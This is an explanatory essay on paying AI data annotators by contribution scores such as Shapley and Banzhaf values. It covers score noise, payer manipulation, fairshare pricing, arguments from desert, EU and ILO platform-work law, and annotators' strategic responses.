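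An annotator's whole output affects the model more than one photograph does, so scores for annotators should be steadier. How much steadier depends on the size of the annotator's effect relative to the noise. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), which concerns payments for better training methods, reports 26 five-minute runs of a small language model. Halving the batch size improved the model's score by about three times the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, and changing the network's depth improved it by about nine times that standard deviation. Those are large changes, and one annotator among thousands would usually have a far smaller effect. The true noise may also be greater, because runs of the same recipe differed only in their starting weights.

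When the effect of data varies between runs, the developer also has to decide which effect to pay for. In an example adapted from Panda and colleagues, Amina's data improves accuracy by 0.1 points in every run, while Ben's improves it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Their average contributions are equal, but a developer that trains once would prefer Amina's data, while one that trains many models and releases the best would prefer Ben's. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, identify training examples that greatly change the distribution of results between runs without necessarily changing the average. A developer might value data that makes bad runs rarer, but a payment based on the average would leave out part of that benefit.

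### A payer who wants a particular result

A developer acting in bad faith could use the same freedom to direct money to a vendor in which it has a stake. Diehl and Wilson prove that a biased valuator needs little computation to find a favourable utility function, compared with calculating the values themselves.

Most of the computation in a valuation goes into training models on many groups of contributors. Once the developer has stored the results, it can often use arithmetic alone to recalculate everyone's value under a different rule. This has been proved for three cases. Given a short list of defensible utility functions, the developer can calculate the values under each and keep the function that pays its favoured group most. For rules about small groups, it stores the average score with and without each contributor at every group size. Raising the minimum group size replaces the averages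 for smaller groups with the score of an untrained model, so the developer can try every minimum without training more models.

The third case is the penalty for false positives. Each contributor has one value for true positives and another for false positives, and her total value is the first minus the penalty weight times the second. A group's combined value therefore changes linearly with the weight, and the most favourable weight is always at one end of the permitted range, so the developer has to check only two settings. When there are too many groups to evaluate them all, sampling gives nearly the best choice with high probability, and the computation required grows manageably with the size of the dataset.

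This procedure doesn't require the developer to falsify any figures. The developer in the earlier example could favour Ben just by announcing that one person's judgements are too few to train on. An auditor who repeated the calculation would then confirm that Ben is owed 8.5 points.

A developer could also tamper with the model used for scoring. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) trained simple classifiers on features from three image collections. They picked 50 training images at random from each collection and searched for small changes to the model's weights that would make a chosen image the most influential. They succeeded for between 64% and 88% of the images while keeping accuracy within 3% of the original model's. A 3% loss would be steep in a commercial product, but a dishonest payer could set pay with the altered model and release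 the original. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri also prove that some examples have scores that no choice of weights can manipulate.

Cryptography can rule out some of this. In *ZK-Value*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) imagine a marketplace operator that divides $1 million among hospitals and quietly moves 5% of it from a small rural hospital to a large client. In their system, each hospital publishes a cryptographic commitment, which prevents anyone from swapping its data later. The operator publishes a proof that the scores follow from the committed data and the agreed valuation function. Anyone can check the proof in under five seconds without seeing the data. The system works for a simplified method related to nearest-neighbour classification, not for language models. It also takes the valuation function as given, so it offers no protection against a function chosen to favour the large client.

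### What each remedy would fix

Researchers have proposed several ways to make scores more stable, and a vendor could add others from ordinary payroll practice. Each addresses only some of the reasons scores change.

| Remedy | What it removes or reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional Shapley value | Luck in who else joined the pool | Utility function, data preparation, retraining noise, lasting changes in the pool |
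| Banzhaf weights | Much of the retraining noise; sensitivity to rules about small groups | Other choices of utility function, data preparation, overlap with other people's work |
| Averaging over runs | Retraining noise, at a high cost | Utility function, data preparation, the pool |
| Error bars | Nothing, but they show how large some of the changes are | All four sources |
| Pay bands | The effect on pay of small changes within a band | Changes at the edges of bands, which they enlarge |
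| Agreed utility function | Changes of utility function, and of data preparation if the agreement covers it | The pool, retraining noise |

Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, designed the distributional Shapley value so that an annotator's score would depend on the kind of people who do this work rather than on who happened to sign up. It is the average Shapley value of the annotator's data over all random draws of the other contributors' data from a population. They prove that a small change in the population changes the value only a little, as long as the utility function stays fixed and is not too sensitive to single data points. In a test on four datasets, a seller used this method to price data for buyers who already had some of their own. The seller's ranking of the data generally matched the one each buyer calculated afterwards, although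 the correlation was sometimes only about 0.6.

The distributional values add up to the model's gain only on average, so a vendor that pays by them could go over or under a fixed budget. The developer also has to choose the size of the imagined pool, and larger pools give smaller values. If AI labels permanently replace half the workforce, the population has changed and the scores should change too. A stable score can also be unfair, since an honest annotator with unusual tastes could consistently score low.

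Banzhaf weights have the best record against retraining noise. Wang and Jia define a safety margin as the smallest total amount of noise that could reverse the ranking of two contributors who clearly differ. By their formulas, with ten contributors, the Shapley value's margin is 5.8 times that of leave-one-out, and the Banzhaf value's is 16 times, the largest of any semivalue. The Banzhaf value weights every group of contributors equally, which minimizes the harm that noise in any one group's score can do.

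Banzhaf values are also easier to estimate. The developer flips a coin for each annotator to decide whose data to include, trains a model, and repeats. An annotator's value is the average score of the models trained with her data minus the average score of those trained without it, so every training run helps to estimate every annotator's value.

But the Banzhaf value gives little credit to people whose work overlaps. Suppose ten annotators submit identical judgements that raise accuracy by 12 points, and an eleventh adds 1 point that nobody else could. The eleventh gets 1 point under either method, but each of the ten gets 1.2 points under Shapley and only 0.02 under Banzhaf. If the vendor then scales the Banzhaf values up to cover the full 13 points, the eleventh annotator gets about 10.5 of them. A stable ranking can also be a poor guide to quality. When Wang and Jia gave 10% of the CIFAR-10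 photographs wrong labels and flagged the 10% with the lowest Banzhaf values, only 22% of the flagged photographs were wrongly labelled, compared with 15% using the Shapley value and the 10% that random flagging would have found.

Averaging over repeated runs works with any method, but small effects need many runs. Suppose that removing one annotator's data changes the model's score by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. The developer would need about 800 runs with her data and 800 without it to reduce the margin of error to the size of the effect. Measuring the effect to within 10% would take about 80,000 of each. The developer could instead fix the random seed to make the score repeatable, but a different seed would have given a different score. A dishonest payer could also try several seeds and keep the one that gave the score it wanted.

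Error bars would at least show the uncertainty. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) treats each contributor's data as a sample from a larger supply and calculates the average Shapley value and its variance, with tests on up to 1,000 contributors. *DUPRE* (2025) estimates values for five owners of handwritten-digit data and puts a band around each estimate. The bands narrowed as the researchers evaluated more groups, and the true values always fell inside them when the researchers used the kernel they had designed. Such a band covers only what the researchers allowed to vary, so the band around B's 25% share could be very narrow and still exclude the 33% he would get under the other measure.

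The vendor must also decide what to pay someone whose data is estimated to be worth between $200 and $900. Paying $200 makes the annotator bear the cost of the developer's imprecise measurement, and paying the midpoint ignores the uncertainty. One compromise is to pay in bands, with one rate for the top third of annotators, say, and another for the middle third. Small fluctuations in score then wouldn't affect most people's pay, but they would matter more to anyone near the edge of a band. If scores are evenly spread and the noise has a standard deviation of a fifth of a band's width, about 23% of annotators would change bands when the developer repeated the measurement. Reducing that to 5% would require bands about 23 times as wide as the standard deviation. If the scores were as noisy as those Wang and Jia found for single photographs, bands that wide would put everyone in the same one.

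Agreeing on the utility function in advance is the only remedy here that targets the payer's discretion. Diehl and Wilson suggest that contributors and developers could settle it by consensus, or that regulators could limit the choices. The agreement would have to specify the test set, the scale of the measure, the treatment of small groups and every step of data preparation, preferably before the developer sees any results. It could also require the parties to draw the random seed by lot once everyone has submitted their data. Naggita and LaChance propose the DValCard, a short document recording how a set of values was calculated. It could serve as a template, though it discloses the choices without constraining them.

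Before signing, the parties could check how sensitive the ranking is to the balance between two criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Tamine and colleagues measure how far that balance can shift before a given number of contributors swap places. This takes almost no extra computation once the developer has calculated the values for both criteria. They tested such trade-offs on regression and classification datasets, so the parties would need a trial run on preference data. If the ranking proved fragile, the agreement would still prevent later changes, but it would not give the annotators a reason to accept that particular ranking.

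These remedies are most practical for a handful of large data sources. With five vendors, the developer can train on all 31 combinations of their data, repeat each run many times and agree on the rules with everyone involved. With thousands of individual annotators, each person's data has a smaller effect, and measuring it takes far more runs. Naggita and LaChance conclude that leave-one-out and Shapley-based scores, used naively, are unsuitable for setting fair pay. They suggest that fixing the value of data in advance, independently of any model's performance, would in many cases make it easier to pay people fairly and consistently.

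## From a contribution score to a fair price

Even a perfectly stable contribution score would not determine what an annotator should earn. The score is measured in accuracy points or change in loss, so the developer still has to convert it into money and defend the amount to the annotators. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct proposal, which is to treat annotators as sellers of data and developers as buyers, show both sides the valuation scores, and let the sellers charge as much as those scores justify.

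### How fairshare pricing works

In this model, each seller has a dataset, and each buyer has a language model and a budget. A valuation method such as an influence function scores how much each dataset would improve each buyer's model. The buyer's "utility", here a benefit in money rather than a measure of accuracy, is a fixed amount per unit of score plus a constant. Zhang and colleagues assume that the exchange rate between score and money is known, like the $100 a point in the example of Amina and Ben.

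The sellers move first. Each posts a price, and each buyer then chooses the datasets that leave it with the largest benefit after paying, within its budget. Because everyone can see the scores, a seller can predict how a buyer will respond to any price. She compares the best the buyer could do without her data with the best it could do if she gave her data away. The buyer will pay up to the difference, or up to whatever remains of its budget if that is less. With one buyer and one seller, this gives

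fairshare price = min(utility, budget)

If a developer would gain $100 from a set of judgements and has $500 to spend, the price is $100. If it has only $60, the price is $60, although the judgements are just as useful.

With several buyers, the seller picks the price that brings in the most revenue. Suppose one developer would pay $10 for her data and another $4. She would make $10 from one sale at $10 but only $8 from two sales at $4, so she charges $10. If the second developer would pay $6, she charges both of them $6 and makes $12. Few annotators could set prices this way. They normally hand over their judgements to a single vendor, which sets the rate, and they can accept it or go elsewhere.

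### Why a developer might agree to pay it

A buyer would gain in the short run by paying less than the fairshare price, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it would lose in the long run because underpaid sellers leave. In their simulations, the chance that a seller stays for another period equals the price she received divided by her fairshare price, so a seller who gets half has a 50% chance of staying. Sellers who leave never return. The buyer discounts future gains by a factor δ, so with δ = 0.95 a dollar next period is worth 95 cents today. Zhang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently patient buyer does best by paying the fairshare price.

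The proof needs more than patience, however. With this rule for who stays, and data whose value never changes, their condition on the discount factor reduces to

fairshare price ≤ δ × utility

The buyer must therefore keep part of the value. Suppose the data is worth $100 in every period and δ is 0.95. A developer with a budget of $90 pays $90 and keeps $10 each period, or $200 in total after discounting. If it paid nothing, it would get $100 of data once and lose the seller, so it does better by paying the fairshare price. With a budget of $98, it would keep only $2 each period, or $40 in total, and would do better to take the data once for nothing. With a budget of $100 or more, the fairshare price is the full $100, and the developer gains nothing by paying it. In Zhang and colleagues' single-seller example, the data is worth 2 and the budget is 1, so the buyer keeps half the value. The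 argument is thus strongest for developers that can't afford the data's full value, and the largest AI companies are the least likely to be among them.

The rule for who stays is also doubtful. Suppose an annotator earns $15 an hour for work that is worth $100 an hour to the developer, and her next-best job pays $12. The rule gives her an 85% chance of quitting after each period. She would probably stay, because people compare a job with the other jobs they could get, and few annotators have any idea what their data is worth. A lawyer with other clients might well quit over a rate she considers insulting. But Zhang and colleagues are especially concerned about annotators in low-wage labour markets, who have fewer alternatives, and a developer could underpay them for years without losing them.

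### What the simulations can show

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated market with two buyers and ten sellers over 100 periods. In each period, every seller offered a new dataset of 300 examples from public collections of medical, mathematical and physical-reasoning questions. The buyers' models were small open ones with about 0.4 to 1 billion weights. The researchers compared four ways of setting prices: the fairshare price, half of it, a random price below it, and a fixed price of 10% of the average utility, which they call exploitative.

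Sellers earned the most under fairshare pricing. Under the exploitative price, buyers gained at first, but sellers left and buyers then ran short of data. The better-funded buyer came out ahead with fairshare pricing after 32 periods when δ was 0.999, 38 when it was 0.99, and 44 when it was 0.98. The other buyer gave up more in the short term.

The simulation involved no human workers and used a rule that made underpaid sellers leave, so it could not test whether real annotators would. Under that rule, a seller paid half the ideal price has about a 6% chance of remaining after four periods, and nine out of ten sellers paid a tenth of the ideal price leave after one. No one has measured what fraction of their data's value annotators now receive, so the 10% price may be far below or far above current pay.

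The "low-budget" buyer could also spend 90% to 95% of the total utility of all ten datasets, and the "high-budget" buyer 95% to 100%. These large budgets help explain the long wait. In the one-seller version, a buyer whose budget is 97.5% of the data's value keeps 2.5% of it per period, and needs about 40 periods to match what it could have made by paying a tenth of the value until the seller left. If a period is a month, that is more than three years. In this business, instructions change within weeks, and AI labels may replace an annotator's work before then.

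In a second set of simulations, the researchers varied the valuation method. Buyers that used valuation scores generally ended up with better models than buyers that gave every example the same value or a random one. A dot product of gradients offered the best balance of performance and compute. The researchers checked those scores by training the model for a single step on each example and measuring the change. The rank correlation was 0.54 for mathematics and 0.42 for physical reasoning. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, they would put about a third of all pairs of examples in the wrong order. The check was also lenient, since a dot product of gradients is itself an estimate of what one training step would do. Neither figure measures what would happen if the developer retrained the model without someone's data.

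Models trained on data chosen by either method performed similarly once the buyers had bought enough of it. A developer that buys thousands of examples can tolerate many small errors because overpaying for some examples offsets underpaying for others, but this doesn't make up the loss to an annotator whose work the method underrates.

### Three identical annotators at the market

Fairshare pricing works poorly for the three annotators who submitted identical judgements. Any one set alone produces the whole 12-point improvement, worth $1,200 at $100 a point. A developer that priced each set by what it adds to the other two would therefore pay all three annotators nothing, as under leave-one-out.

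In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues simulate, sellers arrive one at a time, and each sets a fixed price based only on the current market. Suppose the developer's budget is not a constraint. The first annotator asks for $1,200, the second asks for slightly less, and the third slightly undercuts the second, so the developer buys only from the third. Since the order is shuffled every period, each annotator would average about $400 over many periods, which happens to be her Shapley value. But in any one period, two of the three are not paid for their work. If they could revise their prices after seeing each other's, they would undercut each other until the price reached zero, because their work is already done and any payment is better than none.

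Zhang and colleagues avoid this outcome by assuming that the price always covers the seller's costs. This leaves open what to do when it doesn't, or when sellers exaggerate those costs. They chose a market model over a cooperative division like Shapley's because binding agreements among large numbers of gig workers are impractical. But these three need such an agreement. If they sold their judgements through a union or cooperative, they could charge $1,200 and take $400 each.

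### The argument from desert

Even if the developer could measure contributions exactly and every annotator's data was worth something, it would still need a reason to think that fair pay is proportional to contribution. The usual reason is desert, the idea that what people have done can give them a claim to a reward. On this view, an annotator who has made a model better deserves a share of the developer's profit from the improvement, in proportion to her contribution.

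The way annotators are paid now makes this argument appealing. A man in Boston may earn several times as much as a woman in Nairobi whose judgements are equally useful. By this argument, their equal contributions give them equal claims to pay. Paying by contribution would remove differences that come only from where people live or which vendor they found first.

Economists had a version of this debate more than a century ago. In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), the economist John Bates Clark responded to the charge that employers rob workers of part of what they produce. He argued that under free competition, wages tend towards the worker's marginal product, the output an employer would lose with one fewer such worker. Clark took this amount to be what the worker creates. On this view, if capital also earns its marginal product, everyone receives what they produce.

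The economist Frank Knight largely accepted the account of how wages form but rejected the moral conclusion. In *The Ethics of Competition* (1923), he pointed out that people's capacity to produce comes from inheritance, luck and effort, and he suspected that effort mattered least. The philosopher John Rawls added in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a person's moral worth does not depend on how many others offer the same skills. Clark's marginal product and every score in the semivalue family do depend on that number.

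Joint production creates a further problem for Clark. By his definition, Amina and Ben created only 8 of their 17 points, the sum of their leave-one-out values, and the other 9 go to the developer by default. The Shapley value divides those 9 points by treating both people alike, without establishing who produced which part, and it does not answer Knight or Rawls.

### Luck, effort and other people's data

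Knight's objection applies especially to annotators because someone else chooses their tasks. Two equally skilled nurses might work with equal care for the same number of hours. If one gets questions about drug interactions, which the model often answers badly, and the other gets questions about hand washing, which it already answers well, the first nurse's measured contribution could be many times the second's.

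In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), David Miller, a political philosopher who defends desert, distinguishes between two kinds of luck. Luck that affects the performance itself, as when a gust of wind carries an archer's bad shot to the target, undermines a claim to reward. But Miller thinks people can still deserve rewards for what they do with their chances, even if luck determined who got those chances. A defender of pay by value could say that the first nurse was lucky in her questions but really did improve the model. However, the vendor assigned the tasks. It would be odd for the vendor to give someone a task that teaches the model nothing and then cite her lack of contribution as a reason not to pay her.

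Random assignment would even out some of this luck, but slowly. Suppose the standard deviation of a task's value is five times the average value, because a few tasks matter a great deal and most hardly matter. After 100 randomly assigned tasks, an annotator's average would vary by about 50% through luck alone. Reducing this to 10% would take 2,500 tasks. The vendor could instead compare each annotator only with others who worked on the same prompts, but then it would be paying for relative performance rather than contribution. The nurse with the hand-washing questions would earn as much as the one with the drug interactions if each did equally well against her peers.

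Many people also think that effort deserves some reward in its own right. This may be why participants in de Clippel and Rozen's experiments, and in d'Eon and Larson's, gave money to players who had added nothing. Hourly pay rewards effort crudely, by counting time. A defender of pay by measured value can reply that paying for effort alone is also unfair, since a careless annotator who takes all day would earn more than an expert who finishes by lunch. That is a good reason to check the quality of work, but it doesn't show that pay should depend on the work's effect on a model, because careful work on a useless task takes just as much effort and skill as careful work on a valuable one.

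The value of an annotator's work also depends on other people's data. AI labels that duplicate her work, for example, lower its value. If she is paid by Shapley value, she learns the price only after she has done the work, and it depends on colleagues she has never met. One could answer Rawls by saying that all market pay depends on other workers, since a plumber earns less in a town full of plumbers and few people consider that unjust. But the plumber and the customer agree on a price before the work starts.

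A developer could address much of the problem of luck, and this last objection too, by paying for expected contribution instead of measured contribution. It would use past valuations to estimate how much a typical careful judgement on drug interactions improves the model, then set a fixed rate for that kind of task and pay it however useful each judgement proved. Annotators would know what they would earn, and the developer would carry the risk that some of the work proves redundant. This is much like an ordinary piece rate, with valuation used to set the rates. The developer could no longer claim to pay each person exactly what she contributed, and it would need a separate check on quality, because a careless judgement would earn as much as a careful one.

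### The developer's own share

Amina's and Ben's values have so far added up to the whole improvement, which leaves no credit for the developer. But the developer supplied the computers and engineers, and without them the judgements would have improved nothing. If the developer counts as a third contributor, the gain is zero for any group without the developer, and the Shapley formula divides the 17 points very differently, as the table shows.

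| Who counts as a contributor | Amina | Ben | Compute and engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina and Ben | 9.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Amina, Ben and the developer | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Amina, Ben, a computing firm and an engineering team | 2.4 | 1.8 | 12.8 |

The annotators' joint share falls from 100% to 41% when the formula includes the developer, and to about 25% in the last row, where computing and engineering are listed separately but everyone does the same work. Each additional essential contributor takes a share, so a developer could reduce its annotators' pay by splitting itself into more departments. The people who wrote the base model's training text could also ask to be listed as contributors.

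Fairshare pricing goes to the other extreme. If the buyer can afford it, a lone seller receives the full value of the improvement and the developer keeps nothing for its computers or engineers. If the suppliers of computing and engineering were instead paid market rates and the annotators divided the remainder, the annotators would be the only people in the project whose income depended on its success, and they would get nothing if the model lost money. We can't use the principle that pay should follow contribution to choose between these divisions until somebody decides who the contributors are.

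### A guaranteed wage with a bonus

A moderate version of the proposal pays everyone a guaranteed hourly wage and uses measured value only for a bonus. In the earlier example, seven of the ten annotators prefer short answers and have values of 5.5 points each, and the other three prefer long answers and have values of −6.2 each. Suppose each works 20 hours and the developer has $4,000 to pay them. If it divided the money in proportion to positive values, each of the seven would get $571 and the other three would get nothing for 20 hours of honest work. If it paid everyone $15 an hour and divided the remaining $1,000 the same way, each of the seven would get $443 and each of the three would get $300.

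The three still earn about a third less for disagreeing with the majority, so the wage reduces the unfairness of a bad score but doesn't remove it. The wage does more to protect workers from risk, since a developer with thousands of annotators can absorb a few unproductive tasks much more easily than a person who has rent to pay. The size of the bonus should also reflect how reliable the scores are. If retraining the model typically changes a score by half, a worker's income changes by about 5% when the bonus is 10% of it, and by 25% when the bonus is half.

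A mixture of this kind is also closer to how de Clippel and Rozen's participants divided a reward, which was somewhere between an equal split and the Shapley value. They were dividing prizes, not wages, so their choices don't show how large a bonus should be, but they do suggest that many people would accept some reward for contribution as long as everyone received something.

Money spent on guaranteed pay is not available for bonuses, and some of it will go to people whose data never helped. A developer might respond by hiring fewer people or testing them more strictly before they start. Guaranteed pay also has to cover the hours annotators spend waiting for tasks, which are often unpaid now.

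Zhang and colleagues describe a royalty that could serve as the bonus. Each seller receives a percentage of the value that the buyer's model later generates, instead of a price. They suggest it for buyers that are short of cash or unsure how the model will turn out. If the royalty were an annotator's only pay, her income would depend on the developer's marketing, competitors and accounting. If it supplemented a decent wage, she would share in the model's success and still have her wage if the model failed.

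Annotators' legal right to a minimum wage depends largely on whether they are employees. The Online Citizen's *ILO adopts landmark convention on decent work in the platform economy* (2026) reports that the International Labour Organization adopted a treaty in June requiring at least the applicable minimum wage for platform workers in an employment relationship. Many annotators are independent contractors, and for workers outside an employment relationship, the treaty only calls for governments to consider whether minimum wage rules should apply.

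### Seeing and contesting the score

Fairshare pricing assumes that the annotator can see the same scores as the developer, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the platform or a trusted third party could supply them. They say this shared access supports procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision is made. Many annotators don't even have a clear account of the metrics vendors already use.

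A bare number would not help annotators much. An annotator who learns that she contributed 0.03 points can't tell whether she was careless, had unlucky tasks or agreed with too many colleagues. She would need to know what the developer was trying to improve, how it tested this, how much her score varies when it retrains the model, and which of her judgements lowered her score. She could then contest the scoring of particular judgements before a competent person. Such appeals could often succeed because, as Min and colleagues found, many reasonable labels look harmful when judged by their influence scores.

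The worker could not check the calculation herself, because she has neither her colleagues' data nor the computers to retrain the model. Even with a cryptographic proof of the arithmetic, she would not know whether the utility function was reasonable. She would need an expert on her side, or a court that can demand the records, to find out.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, creates rights of roughly this kind. It covers platforms that organise paid work done in the EU, including work done entirely online, wherever the platform is based. The recitals, which give the reasons for the law, mention platforms for small remote tasks "such as tagging". An annotator in Lisbon who works for an American platform would therefore be covered if the platform uses automated systems to monitor the work or make decisions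 about it. An annotator working in Nairobi would not be covered, even if the AI developer were French.

The directive applies to systems that "take or support" decisions about earnings, including the pricing of individual assignments. A contribution score that feeds into pay fits this description even if a manager signs off on every payment. The platform would have several duties:

- **Before the work.** It must tell people in plain language, no later than their first working day, which kinds of data the system uses, its main parameters and their relative importance. It must do so again before any change that affects working conditions.
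- **When it decides.** It must explain any such decision on request and name a contact person who is competent to discuss it. If it refuses to pay for work, or takes a decision that affects an essential part of the contract, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.
- **After a complaint.** It must answer a request for review in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the person's rights, it must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

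For pay by value, the main parameters would presumably include the utility function, the make-up of the test set and the rule for small groups. Pay is very likely an essential part of a contract, so a vendor might also have to give each annotator written reasons every time it calculated her pay. Courts have not yet settled either point. European Union law requires a person to make any decision to suspend or remove someone, so a vendor could not automatically drop the annotators with the lowest scores. It does not clearly require a person to make the decision to pay someone a low amount.

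Other provisions address the imbalance in expertise. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before making substantial changes to these systems, and the representatives may bring in an expert. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. Courts can order a platform to disclose confidential evidence. Data-protection authorities can fine platforms that breach the rules on automated systems up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is the same ceiling as in the EU's general data-protection law.

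The directive could rule out some ways of making the score fairer, because it prohibits platforms from processing personal data to infer someone's political opinions, religious beliefs or ethnic origin. Some proposals for protecting minority tastes group annotators by their past choices and train a reward model for each group. If this grouping amounts to inferring annotators' politics or religion, a vendor operating in the EU may not be allowed to do it.

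The directive also does not set the value of a judgement. A developer that gives Ben an extra $100 by treating one person's data as too small to train on could explain its rule clearly and answer Amina's complaint within two weeks without changing anything. The duty to explain is also hard to carry out in practice, because it falls on the platform, while the developer usually holds the model, the test set and the results. A vendor that paid by contribution score would need contracts that require developers to share that information.

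Rights to review have still proved useful in other kinds of platform work. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. They also describe a 2020 case in which a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo's system for allocating shifts. The system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. Its records may have been accurate, but the penalty was unlawful because it ignored why riders had missed work. A contribution score similarly ignores why someone's data did not help.

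### Where the European rules stand

Only four member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, met the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law, according to an EUobserver count cited by Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had completed consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the rules. Simet and Bacciarelli wrote the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not yet published a draft. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn some governments plan to use the occasion to weaken existing labour law.

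On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that delay, and Simet and Bacciarelli note that it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late with a directive on whistleblowers. An annotator in Tallinn may now be able to demand an explanation that one in Berlin can't, because a directive binds governments and reaches companies through national law. Until a country acts, its annotators generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

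Older law offers some protection in the meantime. In August, before the deadline, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. It is less certain how much existing rules would help someone who kept her account but received a low payment.

The directive also makes it easier for annotators to claim a minimum wage. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Courts must consider how the platform uses automated systems to organise the work. A vendor that scored every judgement and adjusted pay to match might therefore strengthen its annotators' claim to be employees, and so to receive a minimum wage, which a pure contribution scheme would not guarantee.

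For annotators outside Europe, the best prospect is a new international treaty, the ILO's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026*, which covers online as well as local work. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* describes it as the first global labour standard devoted to platform work. Under the treaty, workers can request a written explanation and human review of significant automated decisions that harm them, including decisions not to pay. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, says platforms can't escape the treaty by using intermediaries or operating across borders. But it binds only the countries that ratify it, so a data labeller in Kenya will gain these rights only if her government ratifies and enforces it.

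## How annotators would respond to being paid by score

An annotator who dislikes her score can contest it or change how she works to raise it. The case for paying by value assumes that she would do better work. But she could also overstate her costs, open a second account, guess what the majority wants or let an AI do the work, and any of these may earn her more than working carefully.

### Overstating costs

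Some designs for data markets ask sellers to report what their data costs them to produce, so that the buyer can buy from the cheapest supplier. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) shows that sellers have reason to lie about their costs when a platform pays them by leave-one-out or Shapley value.

Suppose Amina and Ben can both supply batches of interchangeable judgements. The first batch the developer buys is worth $100 to it, the second $90, the third $70 and the fourth $10. Amina's first batch costs her $20 in time and effort. Because she tires, her second costs $40 and her third $60. Ben's cost him $25, $50 and $75. If both tell the truth, the developer buys the three cheapest batches, two from Amina and one from Ben. Without Amina it would buy two from Ben, so her leave-one-out payment is the value of the third batch, $70. Her two batches cost her $60,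 so she gains $10.

If she instead claims that her batches cost $30, $60 and $90, the developer buys one from her and two from Ben. It still has three batches, so it still pays her $70, but her one batch costs only $20 and she keeps $50. Her honest report had saved Ben $50 of work, and she got no credit for that under leave-one-out pay. Shapley pay averages the $70 with the value of what she would supply alone. She gets $165 if she is honest, or $105 after costs, and $130 if she exaggerates, or $110 after costs.

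Fan and colleagues simulated a market with one buyer and three sellers. Under Shapley pay, a seller whose true cost was 5 did best by reporting 8, which made the market about 8% less efficient. Under leave-one-out pay, the seller did best by reporting 9, although the paper uses 6 to calculate the efficiency loss.

As a remedy, Fan and colleagues adapt a payment rule from the economist Roger Myerson:

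payment = c × f(c) + ∫ f(u) du, with u running from c to infinity

Here c is the cost the seller reports, and f(u) is the workload the buyer would give her if she reported u. For Amina, c is the reported cost of her first batch, which counts as one unit of work. Her second batch costs twice as much, so it counts as two. If she honestly reports $20, she supplies three units, and the first term is $60. She would have supplied both batches with any report up to $25, and one batch with any report from there up to $70. The integral therefore adds 3 × $5 + 1 × $45 = $60, for a total of $120, of which she keeps $60 after her costs. If she reports $30, she supplies only the first batch, receives $30 + $40 = $70, and keeps $50. She now earns more by reporting honestly, because the integral already pays her what she could have gained by lying.

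Fan and colleagues prove that no smaller payment can make honesty each seller's best strategy while covering every seller's costs. But to calculate the payment, the buyer has to work out how much data it would have bought from Amina at many other prices. A related rule, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, is easier to compute and also pays Amina $120, but it still requires retraining the model without each seller's data in turn.

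The Myerson rule also requires the platform to know what the data is worth to the developer. Fan and colleagues prove that if the developer keeps this value private, no rule can get honest reports from both sides, leave everyone better off for taking part, avoid an outside subsidy and still choose the best allocation. The Myerson rule also makes people honest only about their costs, so an annotator could report those truthfully and then click at random. Vendors that post a fixed rate avoid the problem of getting honest cost reports, because annotators can only accept or decline the rate.

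### Opening a second account

If one of the three annotators who submitted identical judgements opens a second account and resubmits her work, each account's Shapley value falls from 4 points to 3, so she gets 6 points and her two colleagues get 3 each. She gains nothing under raw Banzhaf values, because each account is then worth 1.5 points and her total stays at 3. A third account would reduce it to 2.25. But if the vendor uses the scores only to divide a fixed budget, her share rises from a third to a half with two accounts under either method, and would reach 83% with ten.

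A vendor can earn more by splitting its data between separate companies, even when nobody copies anything. Suppose two vendors each supply two batches of similar data, and successive batches raise accuracy by 16, 8, 4 and 2 points. Valued as two contributors, the vendors get 15 points each. If one of them registers its two batches under separate companies, the Shapley values become 8 for each company, or 16 in total, and 14 for the other vendor. Splitting helps because small contributors more often arrive early, when each batch adds the most.

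Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a "shell company attack". They prove that the attack works on average when the gains from extra data level off roughly as they do here. They propose calculating a Shapley value for each item of data and paying each group the sum for its items. In the example, both vendors then get 15 points however they register. They prove that this is the only method that keeps the usual Shapley axioms, adapted to groups, and makes a group's value independent of how everyone else is grouped. They also found a way to estimate a large group's total directly, which takes far fewer evaluations than valuing every item.

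They tested the remedy by fine-tuning an image generator on 30 logos from each of four brands. When they split Google's and Sprite's logos into sets of 20 and 10, the ordinary method gave both brands more credit. Google and Sprite even got more credit than Vodafone for images requested as Vodafone logos. With the new method, each brand's share of the credit hardly changed after the split.

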